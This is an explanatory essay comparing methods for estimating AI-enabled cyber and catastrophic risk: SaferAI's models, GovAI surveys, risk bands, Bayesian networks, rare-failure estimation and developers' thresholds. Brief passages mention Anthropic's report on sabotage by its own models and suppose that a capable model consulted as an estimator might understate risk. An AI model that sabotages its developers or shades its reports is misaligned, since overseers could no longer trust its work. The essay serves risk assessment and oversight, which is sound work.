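Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They worked in two rounds with a discussion in between, which took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models playing the part of experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but often gave smaller increases for quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates were also more confident, especially for highly capable AI. Nobody knows which group is right, but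 if the human experts are, the estimates for the other eight scenarios probably understate the risk.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems at the time of the study raised the expected damage above the baseline. Systems that could solve every benchmark task would raise it significantly further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The models also show where attacks tend to fail. In the small-company scenario, gaining higher privileges on a computer is a bigger obstacle than moving to other computers without AI, but a smaller one with current AI. A company can use this finding to decide where to strengthen its defences even if the dollar total is wrong. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact totals for decisions.

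SaferAI acknowledges several weaknesses. One is that the simulation treats the factors as independent, which can make its range far too narrow. Suppose each of the seven numbers in the example has a 90% range of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total is a factor of about 2.9 in either direction. If the errors all rise and fall together, the range is a factor of 17 in either direction, and the average damage is about 3.6 times higher than the independent calculation gives.

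The models also keep defences fixed while attackers improve, but companies will use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, even raises the possibility that AI will reduce cybercrime overall.

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with records of real incidents, and those records may be of limited use for testing them. GovAI found the data too incomplete to show AI gradually increasing cybercrime, because victims under-report attacks and definitions keep changing.

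Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker, although several scenarios depend on it. The method also cannot distinguish between AI models that solve every task. Murray and colleagues report Cybench scores of about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% for Claude 4.5, both released in 2025, so a mapping based on these tasks may not stay useful for long.

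### Asking experts for the total

Some researchers doubt that multiplying so many numbers together helps, because an expert who knows what a new AI model can do could estimate next year's damage directly. That estimate could include effects the formula leaves out, such as criminals copying a profitable attack or companies spending more on defence after heavy losses.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate only the total may each have a different scenario in mind. They also cite older studies in which people estimated more accurately after breaking a question into parts. The critics answer part of this well by arguing that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. A direct comparison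 of the two approaches would help, and SaferAI hopes to use both in future.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combined a model with a direct survey. GovAI modelled attackers' ability and willingness to release worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and the damage that would follow. In 2025 it also asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to estimate the likelihood and damage of worm attacks directly. Based on their median estimates, a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 would be about three times as likely if AI made the ability to develop elite exploits widely available. The median expected damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

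An interim version of the same report informed the survey, so the survey is not an independent check on the model. Its answers are also conditional on whether the new capability becomes widely available. If someone puts the chance of such an attack at 10% without the capability and 30% with it (invented figures), and thinks there is an even chance that it will become widely available, their overall estimate should be 20%. Quoting only the 30% would overstate it.

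The wording of a direct question matters too. The 2026 expert survey with the million-death threshold, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, also counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe. Meeting any one condition is enough, so the probability of a catastrophe is at least that of the most likely condition. Cybercrime already costs an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so an expert thinking about financial losses could give a high probability without expecting many deaths. Averaging that answer with one from an expert thinking about pandemics would give a number that is hard to use for either risk.

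### Risk bands for one AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of harm than SaferAI does, but gives coarser answers. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, the ways it can act on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level and ask what harm would become possible. They consider both AI that is very good at something harmful and AI that fails at something useful.

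The assessors then break each scenario into conditional steps, such as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.003, the answer is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 over the chosen period. The assessors report only the band that contains this figure, here 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. They also choose one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths and have equivalents for other kinds of harm. A table converts the band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

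Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide real improvements. Halving the probability in the example would leave it in the same band. A more serious limitation is that the final report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios and does not add their probabilities. Suppose a system has 20 separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing at least 700 people. The chance that at least one happens is about 1%, but each scenario falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

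Reactor analysts avoid this error by adding up their accident sequences. Wisakanto and colleagues partly compensate by using the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, but that does not correct for the number of scenarios. Their risk level can help a developer find the worst scenarios or compare two systems, but it can't be used as a total the way a core damage frequency can.

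### Networks for risks that depend on each other

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that AI has pushed cyber risk past an intolerable level. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable has a probability for each of its possible states and arrows show which variables affect which others. In the paper's phishing example, the variables include how well AI writes and how good the email filter is, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The example illustrates the network's structure but does not calculate a risk.

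Invented numbers show what the arrows add. Suppose there is a 30% chance that attackers have a highly capable AI model. If they do, a message has a 60% chance of passing the filter and then a 50% chance of fooling the employee. If they don't, both chances are 10%. The overall chance of success is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.097

or 9.7%. Multiplying the average chance of passing the filter, 25%, by the average chance of fooling the employee, 22%, gives only 5.5%, because it ignores the shared cause. The network can also learn from events. After one message passes the filter, the probability that the attackers have the capable model rises from 30% to 72%.

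The same network can include defences. The paper cites an experiment in which automated, personalised phishing persuaded 54% of targets to click, against 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that an AI model could detect about 97% of phishing messages. If it worked equally well against the personalised messages, about 1.5% of targets would receive one and click, so an estimate that left out detection would be 36 times as high.

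The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, however, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Large networks also need many estimates. An outcome with ten possible causes, each present or absent, requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Even with a well-supported probability, society rather than statisticians would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

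### Failures too rare to find by sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, has studied the narrower question of how likely an AI model is to behave catastrophically on one input drawn at random from a stated distribution. Running the model on many inputs and counting the failures can miss rare ones. If the model fails once in a billion inputs, a test of a million has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. A million-input test with no failures supports an upper limit of three failures per million, by the rule used for accident-free reactor-years. For a model that receives a billion requests a day, that limit would allow 3,000 failures a day.

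In 2024 the centre's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared better methods on very small language models. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used the model choosing a particular unlikely word fragment as its next output. They measured the fragments' probabilities by running about four billion inputs, and selected fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate each probability from about 65,000 runs.

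One approach was importance sampling, which tests dangerous inputs more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strange phrase appears in one of every 10 million normal inputs, and the model fails on 10% of inputs that contain it. A tester puts the phrase in half of the test inputs and sees failures in 5% of the whole test. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0000001 / 0.5, so the estimate is

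0.05 × 0.0000002 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million, which a few hundred test inputs are enough to estimate roughly. The other approach models the usual pattern of activity inside the network and calculates how likely an extreme pattern would be. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Importance sampling works only if the tester's search reaches the dangerous inputs. If a phrase that causes failures never appears in the test, the estimate leaves out those failures, just as a reactor assessment omits an accident sequence nobody thought of. A single fragment of a word is also much easier to recognise than a catastrophe, which might take an AI agent thousands of steps to cause.

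In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the highest ones in a larger set of queries. The forecasts worked for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set. This is useful, but going from a million test queries to a trillion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so neither method's input distribution describes those inputs well.

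### What developers publish instead

Frontier developers have mostly published capability thresholds. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the cyber thresholds in force in January 2026 and found that they generally lacked explicit probabilities. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, applied to a model that removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to "sufficient uplift" but did not quantify it.

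A few frameworks did contain numbers. The start-up Magic set one of its thresholds at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Meta's thresholds included finding software vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early OpenAI draft used a doubling of productivity on cyber tasks, but the company later removed this threshold. xAI defined a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures describe what a model can do or how bad an event would be, but not how likely the event is, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

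Many frameworks also compare a new model with earlier AI models, which lets risk grow unnoticed. If each of ten releases raised the expected damage by 20% over the previous one, each increase might look acceptable, but the expected damage would end up about six times as high as at the start. Reactor regulators track the combined effect of small changes for the same reason.

Reports on particular models have also described risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Readers could reasonably take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and those odds would justify quite different precautions.

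Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use risk thresholds to help set these capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because they are defined by how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be, but capability thresholds are easier to test. They think decisions should rely more directly on risk estimates if those estimates become more reliable.

SaferAI's models could link the two. Suppose a company decides that its AI model must not add more than $50 million a year to the ransomware damage in the earlier example. A 15% rise in all seven numbers would add $40 million, and a 20% rise would add $62 million. The company would set its capability threshold at the benchmark score where experts expect a rise of about 17%. If the experts were too optimistic, the threshold would be too high, but outsiders could at least see which estimate had produced it.

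### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but AI has caused no extinctions, and people don't agree on what would count as similar. The second is to model the risk from theory, as astronomers can do for asteroid impacts using physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how AI would cause extinction. The third is to rely on the judgment of forecasters, but their success with ordinary questions may not carry over to a unique and very rare event.

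Forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. Months of discussion did little to close this eightfold gap. Past performance cannot easily settle who is right, because nobody has a record of enough questions comparable to extinction. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of a set of independent events, about 300 in a row would have to fail to happen before we could be 95% confident that 1% was too high.

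Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of beliefs about AI risk. This approach works well for cheap measures such as incident reporting. It helps less with an expensive decision, such as whether to stop a training run, if the right answer depends on whether the risk is nearer 3% or 0.4%.

SaferAI's researchers defend rough numbers by citing the Reactor Safety Study. Critics disputed its figures, but the study made reactor engineers write down their assumptions so that others could examine and correct them. It also identified weaknesses that later contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Murray and colleagues similarly hope that publishing detailed estimates will let experts find exactly where they disagree.

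This is a good defence of SaferAI's models, but it gives little support to extinction forecasts. The reactor study was useful mainly for its list of accident sequences, and its total was the least dependable part. A forecaster who says "3%" provides no such list to examine. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to, since SaferAI does not want anyone to base decisions on its totals yet either.

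### Where the specialists agree and disagree

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published a paper on the results of a workshop in which 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed these methods. The paper's co-authors include people who built the SaferAI models, the risk bands and the phishing network, so their agreement that such models are worth developing is weak evidence, though their agreement about the models' weaknesses deserves more weight.

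The participants broadly agreed that general benchmarks are not enough and that tests should fit particular risk scenarios. They also expected the field to need several risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions rank the same safeguard first, a developer can have some confidence in that choice even if the models' damage estimates differ widely. But agreement between models is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same experts or benchmarks.

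The paper warns that current estimates may be lower bounds, because each method covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound can still help a company decide which known risk to reduce first, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

Participants disagreed on how detailed a model should be. More detail can capture more of the ways risks interact, but it requires more guesses. For example, seven uncertain factors have 21 pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45. Many participants doubted that current data could support that much detail.

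They also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few experts understand both AI and the relevant field. Good general forecasters might replace some of these experts, but it is unclear how well they would do on technical questions. Language models are cheap and easy to consult, but they may have the same blind spots as the systems being assessed. A more capable model might even have reason to understate the risk.

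How to validate the risk models remained an open question. Waiting for catastrophes to test them would defeat their purpose, so the paper suggests testing parts of them. Researchers could give an AI model to some novice hackers but not others, then compare the difference in their success at one step of an attack with the experts' estimate.

Such trials would detect large errors more easily than small ones. If AI raised the success rate at one step from 30% to 60%, a trial with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 30% to 36%, the 20% increase in the ransomware example, with the same probability would take about 960 people in each group.
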